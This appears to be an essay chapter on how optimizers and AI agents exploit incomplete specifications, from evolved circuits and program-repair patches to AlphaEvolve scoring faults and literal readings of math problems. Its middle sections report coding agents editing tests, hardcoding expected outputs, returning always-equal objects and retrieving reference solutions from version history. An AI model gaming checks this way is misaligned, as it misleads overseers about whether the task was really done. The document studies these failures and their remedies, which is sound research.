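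A column with a randomly chosen diameter between 22.6 and 100 mm would buckle about 42% of the time. The optimizer's column always buckles, because nothing in its task makes a thicker column better.

Suppose the engineer adds Euler's formula as a constraint and also allows hollow tubes. A tube 100 mm across with a wall of 1.29 mm meets both limits at the original 9.4 kg. A tube 2 meters across with a wall of 0.0637 mm also meets them, but its wall is thinner than a sheet of paper and would crumple. The two tubes weigh the same, so the optimizer could return either one until the engineer adds a constraint on the wall.

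### Patches that pass every test

Research on automatic program repair has measured how often a search returns answers of this kind. GenProg, RSRepair and AE change a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. Their developers had reported that GenProg and AE repaired about half of the defects they were tried on, and that RSRepair repaired all of those it was tried on. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

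Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and not whether its output was right. For at least half of each system's reported repairs, no patch gave the right outputs even on the test inputs. Most of the patches that did pass were still wrong:

| System | Defects tried | Repairs reported | Defects with a patch that really passes | Defects with a correct patch | Passing patches that only delete functionality |
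|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

A typical patch removed a block of code or made the program exit early. Some patches removed useful features or introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, so it did at least as well as each of the more complex systems.

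The data are good because the researchers examined whole sets of patches and found a test that exposed each wrong one. The count of correct patches slightly understates repair performance, since 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did, not bugs.

The researchers also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and the tests that had exposed its wrong patches. It produced no patches, because the stronger tests excluded the wrong ones and it could not find correct ones. A later system, SPR, has a search space that contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only 3 of those patches are in GenProg's search space.

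Long and Rinard, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*, show how rare correct patches are even in better systems. In SPR and its successor Prophet, they typically found at most one correct patch per defect, along with orders of magnitude more wrong patches that pass all the tests. A random choice among the passing patches would therefore almost always be wrong. Prophet still repaired 14 of the 105 defects correctly, because it had learned from a large collection of human patches what a good one tends to look like.

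### Evolved creatures and circuits

Lehman and colleagues describe simulated creatures that Karl Sims scored by how fast they moved over the ground. Sims hoped they would evolve ways of walking, but some evolved tall, rigid bodies and reached high speeds by falling over.

In the best-known case in electronics, Thompson evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a chip with rewritable connections (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1997). Thompson measured each candidate on the real chip instead of simulating it. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the search took thousands of generations to produce a working circuit, which used no clock or external components.

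Some cells in the final circuit had no connected path to its output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. In a digital model, an unconnected cell cannot affect the output, so these cells must have acted through some physical effect that the model leaves out. The circuit met its specification on the chip where it evolved, but someone who wanted a design for other chips could not assume it would work on them.

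*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* explains how an evolved circuit could work as a radio receiver. A search on real hardware can use any stable property of its surroundings, even one the experimenter didn't specify. Engineers normally restrict signals to fixed ranges and coordinate their timing, which makes circuits predictable but also excludes most designs that rely on such properties.

These stories can't be used to estimate how often optimizers exploit incomplete constraints. Lehman and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and their collection omits ordinary searches that returned what people wanted. Published papers are no better as a sample, because researchers who get such a result usually fix the bug and don't write about it.

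### Faults in AlphaEvolve's scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, also searches by variation and selection, but a language model writes the variations. The user supplies a program that scores each candidate. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In several other attempts, a candidate got a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring program.

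One problem asks how few triangles a large network can contain. Let ρ be the share of pairs of points that have a connection, and t the share of triples that form a triangle. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks. The scoring program plotted ρ and t for each, joined neighboring dots with straight lines and measured the area below them, where a smaller area was better. But the true minimum bulges upward between some of the dots, so a straight line can pass beneath it:

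```
Network with ρ = 1/2:          t = 0
Network with ρ = 2/3:          t = 0.222
Straight line at ρ = 0.6:      t = 0.133
True minimum at ρ = 0.6:       t = 0.142
```

AlphaEvolve placed its dots where the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible and got a better score than the true solution. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with a bound that can never fall below the true minimum. At ρ = 0.6, the bound from these two networks is 0.222, which is too high. AlphaEvolve could lower it only by finding a better network. With the new bound, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

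In another problem, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that the program integrated incorrectly. The researchers would now allow only step functions with limited height and fixed step width, a restriction that worked well on similar problems.

In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, rounding errors could have made nearly parallel cylinders pass as a solution, so the researchers required in advance that the cylinders meet inside a cube with sides of length 100. A gap in the tests had a milder effect on a tiling problem. The prompt asked for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but the scoring program tested only sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for those sizes but unreliable for others.

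The researchers could recognize the false triangle result because mathematicians had already found the true minimum. Open problems have no known answer to check against, and an unexpected result may be right. Georgiev and colleagues believed that a certain constant could not be smaller than 0.6 for polynomials of degree 5, but AlphaEvolve's search suggested about 0.543. The researchers had overlooked that 0.6 would require five nonzero real numbers of equal size that add up to zero, which is impossible because five is odd. Another mathematician later proved the smaller value.

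### Tests that contradict the written task

An optimizer may have no information about what its user wants beyond the score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested AI coding agents that also had a written description of each programming task. The study changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description may ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass violated the written task.

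GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, when the researchers had altered one expected result, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered result. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognized the test input and returned the answer the test required, or returned an object that compares as equal to everything.

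Several changes to the setup lowered these rates:

| Change | Model | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | software projects | 66% | 54% |
| A way to report a faulty task and stop | GPT-5 | software projects | 54% | 9% |
| A way to report a faulty task and stop | o3 | software projects | 49% | 12% |
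| One attempt instead of up to ten | average of all models | software projects | 38% | 33% |

Giving agents an explicit way to stop greatly reduced these passes, which suggests that many of them did not come from misunderstanding the task. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. The percentages do not measure how often agents exploit tests in ordinary work, since every honest solution to these tasks fails.

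### Audits from 2026

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five existing benchmarks, where honest solutions can pass. They recorded a violation if there was evidence that an agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation to get credit. One common route was to look up the reference solution in a project's version history. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repairs, the results were:

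| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates rose steeply and then fell in the newest models. Part of the fall could be an artifact, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it and drop out of the comparison. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. The agents' network access and other settings also differed between runs, so the audit cannot show what caused the changes.

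*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a copy of the solution or the tests where an agent can find it and records every access, so it doesn't have to judge the agent's intentions. Agents may also use shortcuts that it does not record, so its rates are lower bounds on shortcut use.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the tests an agent can see and what the user asked for. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine features in ways that the written specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

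Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on average on the hidden tests, depending on the search method. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Giving the agents more search steps did not remove the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse.

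In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests in a table. Zhao and colleagues call every gap reward hacking, the term in AI research for getting a high score without doing the intended task. An honest mistake in how two features interact would produce the same gap, so the figures show how much the visible tests left out but not how much of the gap was deliberate.

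More capable models had smaller gaps on *SpecBench*, but violations on SWE-Bench Pro rose for several model generations. These results are compatible because a more capable model can be better both at building a working system and at finding a solution that someone left accessible.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original tasks, because the agents had less information. Hidden tests also become less useful if a developer uses them to choose among many candidates. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the hidden tests, and an agent submits 100 independent wrong programs, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

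Adding a constraint after each failure works only if the constraint covers the whole problem, not just one instance of it. Luo and colleagues blocked a recorded exploit in one task and found that agents could still reach the same protected information by another route. To check their repairs, they therefore replayed the old exploit, ran new attempts and audited each one that passed. No attempt got through the final repairs, though they tested only three cases. They also describe a system in which one AI attacks a benchmark's tests, another repairs them, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On one benchmark, the system reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to 0%.

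A physical simulation can reveal a failure that nobody wrote a constraint for. A simulation of the thin column could show it buckling, but only if the engineer included a slight bend or a sideways push, because a perfectly straight simulated column under a centered load just gets shorter. More accurate checks take more time. For one AlphaEvolve problem, the researchers had to choose between a fast scoring program with rounding errors and a slower one with exact arithmetic. Measuring real hardware, as Thompson did, avoids errors in the model but can produce a design that depends on the particular device tested.

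Limits on the search exclude some good answers along with the bad ones. Restricting AlphaEvolve to step functions excludes any better function of another kind. On average, allowing ImpossibleBench's agents only one attempt lowered cheating by 5 percentage points but also lowered honest success on the original tasks from 83% to 80%.

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a result can be shown to be correct by computation or certified by an expert. An expert can catch omissions that no test covers, if they ask the right question. In an earlier study of GenProg, developers answered questions about how easy its patches were to maintain, and Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of the developers considered the patches incorrect. Language models can inspect more runs than people can, but on ImpossibleBench they detected only 42% to 65% of the cheating in software projects,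 compared with 86% to 89% on short problems.

### Whether repeated correction converges

One reply is that engineers have always added constraints as failures occur, until the list covers everything that matters in practice. Euler published his work on buckling in the eighteenth century, for example, and building codes now require engineers to check for it. No competent engineer would give an optimizer only the stress limit.

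This reply works well for columns and for some parts of chip design. Google DeepMind (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit. The new circuit had to pass established verification before use. Engineers can state the correct output of an arithmetic circuit for every input, so a shortcut that gives wrong results is unlikely to pass.

Newer fields also show some evidence of convergence. Luo and colleagues found that most exploits by new models fit categories the team already had, and that a few recurring weaknesses accounted for many of the violations.

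But mature fields also limit which designs an optimizer may consider. Their constraints come from failures of structures and circuits that people have built, and their conventions keep new designs similar to those. Thompson's circuit was unusually efficient because the search ignored such conventions. An engineer who wants similar efficiency has to consider unfamiliar designs, for which the list of constraints can't be relied on.

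A list of constraints that was adequate for one optimizer can be inadequate for a stronger one. The version histories in SWE-Bench Pro did little harm when models such as GPT-5.1 rarely used them, but they undermined most of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on the tasks compared. Even when repeated correction excludes every wrong answer, the optimizer may then produce no answer at all, as happened with GenProg once its tests were strong enough.

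## Literal and charitable answers to underspecified problems

A missing constraint is easiest to repair when everyone agrees on what the task was, but some problems are worded ambiguously, so a solver has to decide what would count as an answer before looking for one. Literal solving means answering the task exactly as written, whatever its author probably meant. Charitable interpretation means answering the task its author most plausibly meant, where that differs from the text. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems whose wording allowed an easier answer than many mathematicians wanted.

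### Four ways to settle the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows. If u is the velocity at each point and time, the main equation is:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u   =   νΔu      −   ∇p       +   f
acceleration         friction     pressure     external force
```

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its speed at some point grows to infinity in a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot do this, so a blowup would tell people about the equations and not about water. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution. The official text, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem:

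| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | none | every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | a repeating pattern | none | every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | unbounded | any smooth force allowed | some flow breaks down |
| D | a repeating pattern | any smooth force allowed | some flow breaks down |

A and C could both be true, if fluids left alone always flow smoothly but a suitable force can make one blow up. A blowup without a force would refute A and prove C, because C allows a force of zero. A blowup that relies on a force would prove C but leave A open.

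On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force can blow up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model formalized it in Lean in another 17 hours. The fluid starts at rest, moves only within a bounded region and has finite energy, but its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. Duraiswami (2026) notes in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* that the theorem addresses statements C and D of the Millennium Prize problem, but not the statements without a force.

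A force makes the problem easier because a mathematician can choose the flow first. Any flow satisfies the equation if one defines f as whatever is left over after putting the flow into the other terms. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, describe OpenAI's force as a remainder of this kind. The difficulty is that the force must stay smooth even at the moment of the blowup. Two much simpler equations show what this requires:

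```
Flow:              u = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1
du/dt = f:         needs f = 1/(1 − t)², which is also infinite at t = 1
du/dt = u² + f:    needs f = 0
```

In the first equation, the force alone causes the blowup and becomes infinite too, which C would not allow. In the second, the term u² causes the blowup without any force. OpenAI's flow is between these two cases, with a force that is not zero but stays finite and smooth. The proof was therefore far from a trivial way to satisfy the official text. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building blowups from infinite cascades of flows, but their forces were too rough for the Clay problem.

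### What mathematicians had wanted

In the *Scientific American* article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reported in September that most experts think of the problem without a force and want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considered the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations unsolved. Martínez-Zoroa agreed that most other groups had been working without a force. Córdoba defended including one, since every known fluid is subject to some external force, such as gravity.

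The Clay Institute had adopted Fefferman's text, but for many specialists "the Navier–Stokes problem" had come to mean something narrower. Specialists also differed in their opinions of the result. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) calls it a major advance on the Millennium problem. Fefferman's opinion should count for more than the others, since the intended meaning depends on the person who posed the task. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved".

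The Clay Mathematics Institute has not taken a side on whether a solution should need a force. Three days after the announcement, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from December 4, mentions no decision about the prize and says that the rules rest on correctness and on the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Neither statement discusses the question of a force.

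OpenAI's proof used the Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures*, which matched the official text, so formalization did not cause this disagreement. A reviewer who compared the two would have found nothing to fix, and would have had to ask whether the official text itself was what people wanted.

The published history supports a milder description than Howlett's, which is that the language model "found and exploited a loophole" in the question. OpenAI had its agents work on several variants of the problem, and the agents' approach built on a program that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had pursued openly. By contrast, the agents that altered tests on ImpossibleBench violated written instructions.

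### Removing the force

Later in September, Constantin and colleagues proved a theorem about flows that share two features with OpenAI's. Near the singular point, the average of the flow around an axis grows no faster than certain rates, and inside a shrinking core the flow is exactly symmetric about that axis. Their theorem says that such a flow cannot blow up if the force is analytic and bounded together with its first two derivatives in space. An analytic function is one whose values in any small region determine it everywhere else. Zero is analytic, so the theorem covers the case without a force. The argument has three main steps:

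1. If the force is analytic in space, so is the velocity at every moment before the supposed blowup.
2. An analytic flow that is symmetric in the core must be symmetric throughout the surrounding region.
3. A symmetric flow within those growth rates, under a bounded force of this kind, keeps a finite speed.

OpenAI's force avoids the first step because it is zero in some regions and nonzero in others, which is impossible for an analytic function on a connected domain. In October, Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026) reached the same conclusion under a weaker condition in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows*. They require only that the force's tendency to make the fluid spin be the same at every angle around the axis.

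Howlett reported that the September theorem showed OpenAI's method could never solve the full problem. That is fair for constructions with both features, but the theorem does not exclude other kinds of blowup. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a blowup without force, which they had found with Claude and formalized in Lean. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Their result refutes statement A. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), submitted the day before, gained a section acknowledging the result.

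A week later, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) showed that the force in the original type of blowup can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving at the start. The literal answer to C thus led to further mathematics, even for people who had wanted an answer to A.

### Answers to 700 open Erdős problems

The Navier–Stokes case is one problem with an unusually careful text. A study by Feng and colleagues (2026), *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gives a better idea of how often literal answers miss the point. Its authors ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on 700 problems that Bloom's Erdős website listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and experts graded 200 candidate answers:

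| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of Aletheia's answers, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those, about four-fifths, interpreted the problem in a way that Erdős had not meant, often making it trivial. An AI system is more likely to succeed on a problem that has an easy reading, so such problems are overrepresented among the successes, and the four-fifths figure does not show how many of Erdős's problems are badly worded. If each of the 50 answers concerned a different problem, they came from about 7% of the 700 problems. Others may have had misleading readings that Aletheia did not find or could not solve.

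Of the 13 useful answers, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts 5 as seemingly new and 8 as already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only 4 that Aletheia found on its own.

A proof assistant could have removed the flawed proofs but not the misread questions, as Joseph Myers pointed out in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a discussion among Lean users started by Asher (2026). Translating the answers into Lean would help separate the 137 flawed ones from the other 63, but would help much less in deciding whether the 63 had proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto said he had pushed for automatic translation but failed because people would have had to verify every formal statement. Ralf Stephan also blamed Erdős, whose problems often depend on unstated assumptions.

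### Erdős Problem 124

Erdős stated Problem 124 in three papers. As Tao noted when an AI system solved it in November 2025, two of them leave out a key hypothesis. The version without it reads, in simplified form:

```
Given:  whole numbers d₁, ..., dᵣ, each at least 3, with
        1/(d₁ − 1) + ... + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.
Asked:  is every large enough whole number a sum of powers of
        these numbers, using each power of each one at most once?
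```

The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. If 1 counts as a power of each base, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, then settles the question. Under this criterion, if an ascending list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list.

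The list here always satisfies Brown's criterion. For any power x in it, the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The condition on the bases ensures that these sums total at least x − 1 over all the bases, as the criterion requires.

The harder version excludes 1, and possibly more of the smallest powers, and requires that the bases have no common factor. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the smallest power is now 3, so 5, 6 and 8 are no longer sums. The question is whether such gaps eventually stop, and the short argument above no longer answers it. The requirement about common factors is necessary because, without 1, sums of powers of even bases are always even.

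Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, found and formalized a proof of the easy version within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who said the Lean statement faithfully formalized a stronger version of the problem on the website. His comparison with the website's text did not settle whether that text gave the version Erdős had wanted. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked Lean users whether the result was a big deal, Buzzard wanted someone familiar with Erdős problems to confirm the statement first.

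### Erdős Problem 728

Problem 728 concerns factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, points out that this has easy answers unless one adds further conditions. If a = n, for example, then k = b and the two products are equal:

```
n = 10, a = 10, b = 8:   k = 8, and 10! × 8! divides 10! × 8!
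```

Since b can be arbitrarily large, the gap is unbounded. A condition such as a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n, for some fixed ε > 0, excludes this family of answers. The website's text was vague, and it was unclear which version Erdős had intended.

On January 4, 2026, Barreto announced a proof of one version, for which GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument and Aristotle the formal proof. Participants in the website's forum agreed that it was only a partial result and settled on the version that should count. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The argument did extend, and Aristotle produced the new formal proof on January 6. The new proof shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many solutions have a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

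Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. That is true of the proof, since Barreto confirmed that nobody had supplied a mathematical observation. But the forum's participants decided which version of the problem to accept, and the AI systems reached that version only after people told them about it.

### The case for literal answers

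Literal solving is predictable because people who agree on a text can agree on what a solver should return. A tool such as Comparator can also check that a proof is about exactly that text. A charitable solver first guesses what the author wanted, and no proof assistant can check that guess.

Literal answers also reveal faults in the text. According to Tao, nobody had noticed that the published versions of Problem 124 followed easily from Brown's criterion until Aristotle solved it. A charitable solver might have recognized the harder version, failed to prove it and returned nothing, leaving the faulty text on the website.

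A literal policy also makes a solver less likely to dismiss a correct result because it is surprising. If AlphaEvolve had treated an unexpectedly low constant as a sign of a badly worded problem, Georgiev and colleagues would have missed the right answer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* remarks that experts mostly care about the Jacobian conjecture's two-dimensional case, which is still open. A solver that worked only on that case would not have found the counterexample in three dimensions.

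These advantages depend on someone examining the answer before acting on it. The forum took about a day to do this for Problem 728. A robot that blocks its neighbor in a maze also exposes a fault in its specification, but only by doing what its designers wanted to prevent.

### The case for charitable answers

Charitable interpretation can save experts a lot of work. Of the 187 useless answers in the Erdős study, 137 had flawed proofs, which a proof assistant could have rejected. The other 50 took an expert to reject, and Feng and colleagues write that they did not have enough experts to evaluate answers to every open problem. As machines find more correct proofs, more of the remaining human work is deciding which of them answer the right question.

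But a charitable solver has to know whose wishes to follow. For the Navier–Stokes problem, Silvestre would have wanted it to look for a blowup without a force, while Fefferman was pleased with one that needed a force. Erdős died in 1996, so for his problems the solver has to rely on his papers and on what mathematicians now find interesting, and the two may differ.

Even a good guess can do harm if the solver does not report it. Suppose a programmer is asked to remove duplicates from a list and guesses that the client wants to drop every number that appears more than once. A client who wanted to keep one copy of each may not find out until much later. A Lean theorem at least shows any condition the solver has added, but someone who reads only the headline "Problem 728 solved" will not see it. A charitable reading is therefore much safer when the solver states it next to the answer.

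### Whether to build in a model of people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes a more general case against charity. It argues for more research on AI systems that do not model human preferences, approval or behavior. In its main example, an AI system designs a transit network for a new city. Experts' approval of the design is good evidence that it works if the system had no information about what people approve of. The evidence is weaker if the system has learned this, because the design may owe some of its appeal to that information.

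The argument also applies to ambiguous problems. Suppose reviewers miss one in ten answers to the wrong question when the solver's misreadings are unrelated to the reviewers' blind spots. If the solver instead searches for answers the reviewers will accept, most of its wrong answers may be ones they miss. Comparing two specifications has the same weakness when their writers share a misunderstanding.

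Kumar and Garrabrant partly accept the reply that models of humans are hard to avoid. Today's strongest provers are language models trained on human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want. Leaving this knowledge out would require a different kind of system, such as the STEM AI that Hubinger discusses, and people would have to specify its tasks far more precisely.

Another reply is that much of the checking does not depend on how well the solver understands people. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so a charitable solver cannot get an invalid one accepted by making it appealing. The problem Kumar and Garrabrant describe can affect only the choice of question, which a reviewer can examine separately if the solver writes it down. By contrast, people have to judge the transit network's design itself, so the objection is much stronger for designs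 of that kind than for theorems.

A system can also know what people want and still not act on it. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 often seems to have detected that a test contradicted the written task and passed the test anyway. Removing its knowledge of people would not have fixed this, and adding to that knowledge might not have helped.

### Courses between the two

A solver does not have to choose one policy for every task. The table applies four intermediate courses to the three cases, with the benefit of hindsight:

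| Course | Knowledge of people it needs | Problem 124 | Problem 728 | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that the answer was too easy | none | likely to help | might help | would not help |
| Ask | enough to notice a doubt | likely to help | did help | experts disagree |
| Follow the field's conventions | habits of the field | might help | likely to help | points to no force |
| Answer several readings | enough to list plausible readings | possible from Erdős's papers | possible | possible |

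Warning that an answer came too easily requires only an estimate of how hard the problem should be. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* already look for suspiciously quick proofs, but nobody has measured how reliable this is. The Erdős study suggests that useful warnings would be hard to produce. Flagging all 63 technically correct answers would have been right 79% of the time, so a useful warning has to avoid flagging the 13 good answers, some of which may also have been easy. A result that took 10,000 agents 88 hours would not have looked suspiciously easy either.

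Asking what was meant has the best experimental support. In the TiCoder study, developers judged programs much more accurately when the system asked them about examples. A system can ask a useful question without predicting the reply. For Problem 728, it could have presented n = 10, a = 10 and b = 8 and asked whether such cases should count. But it has to find the ambiguity first, and it needs someone with the authority to answer. In the Navier–Stokes case, different mathematicians would have given different answers.

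To follow conventions, a solver needs to know how mathematicians usually write, but not what a particular reviewer will approve. It might assume, for instance, that a question about how large something can be excludes families of examples with no limit. People can read and correct a list of such rules, which partly answers Kumar and Garrabrant. The evidence that this approach would work is indirect. Few of the repairs in *Formal Conjectures* involved implicit conventions, so most of the errors there needed some other remedy. Conventions can also exclude legitimate answers, as a rule against external forces would have done for statement C.

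The remaining option is to list the plausible readings and answer as many as possible. An AI system did this in effect when it settled two readings of Erdős Problem 741. The reader can then see what depends on the choice of reading, but the list grows quickly. Five ambiguous words with two meanings each give 32 readings, and the list may still omit the intended one.

Sometimes a single answer satisfies several readings of a problem. A blowup without a force proves statement C and refutes A, so it would have satisfied both Córdoba and Silvestre. A solver can look for such an answer without deciding which reading the problem's author intended, but it may have to solve a harder problem. In this case, the blowup without a force came ten weeks after the blowup with one.
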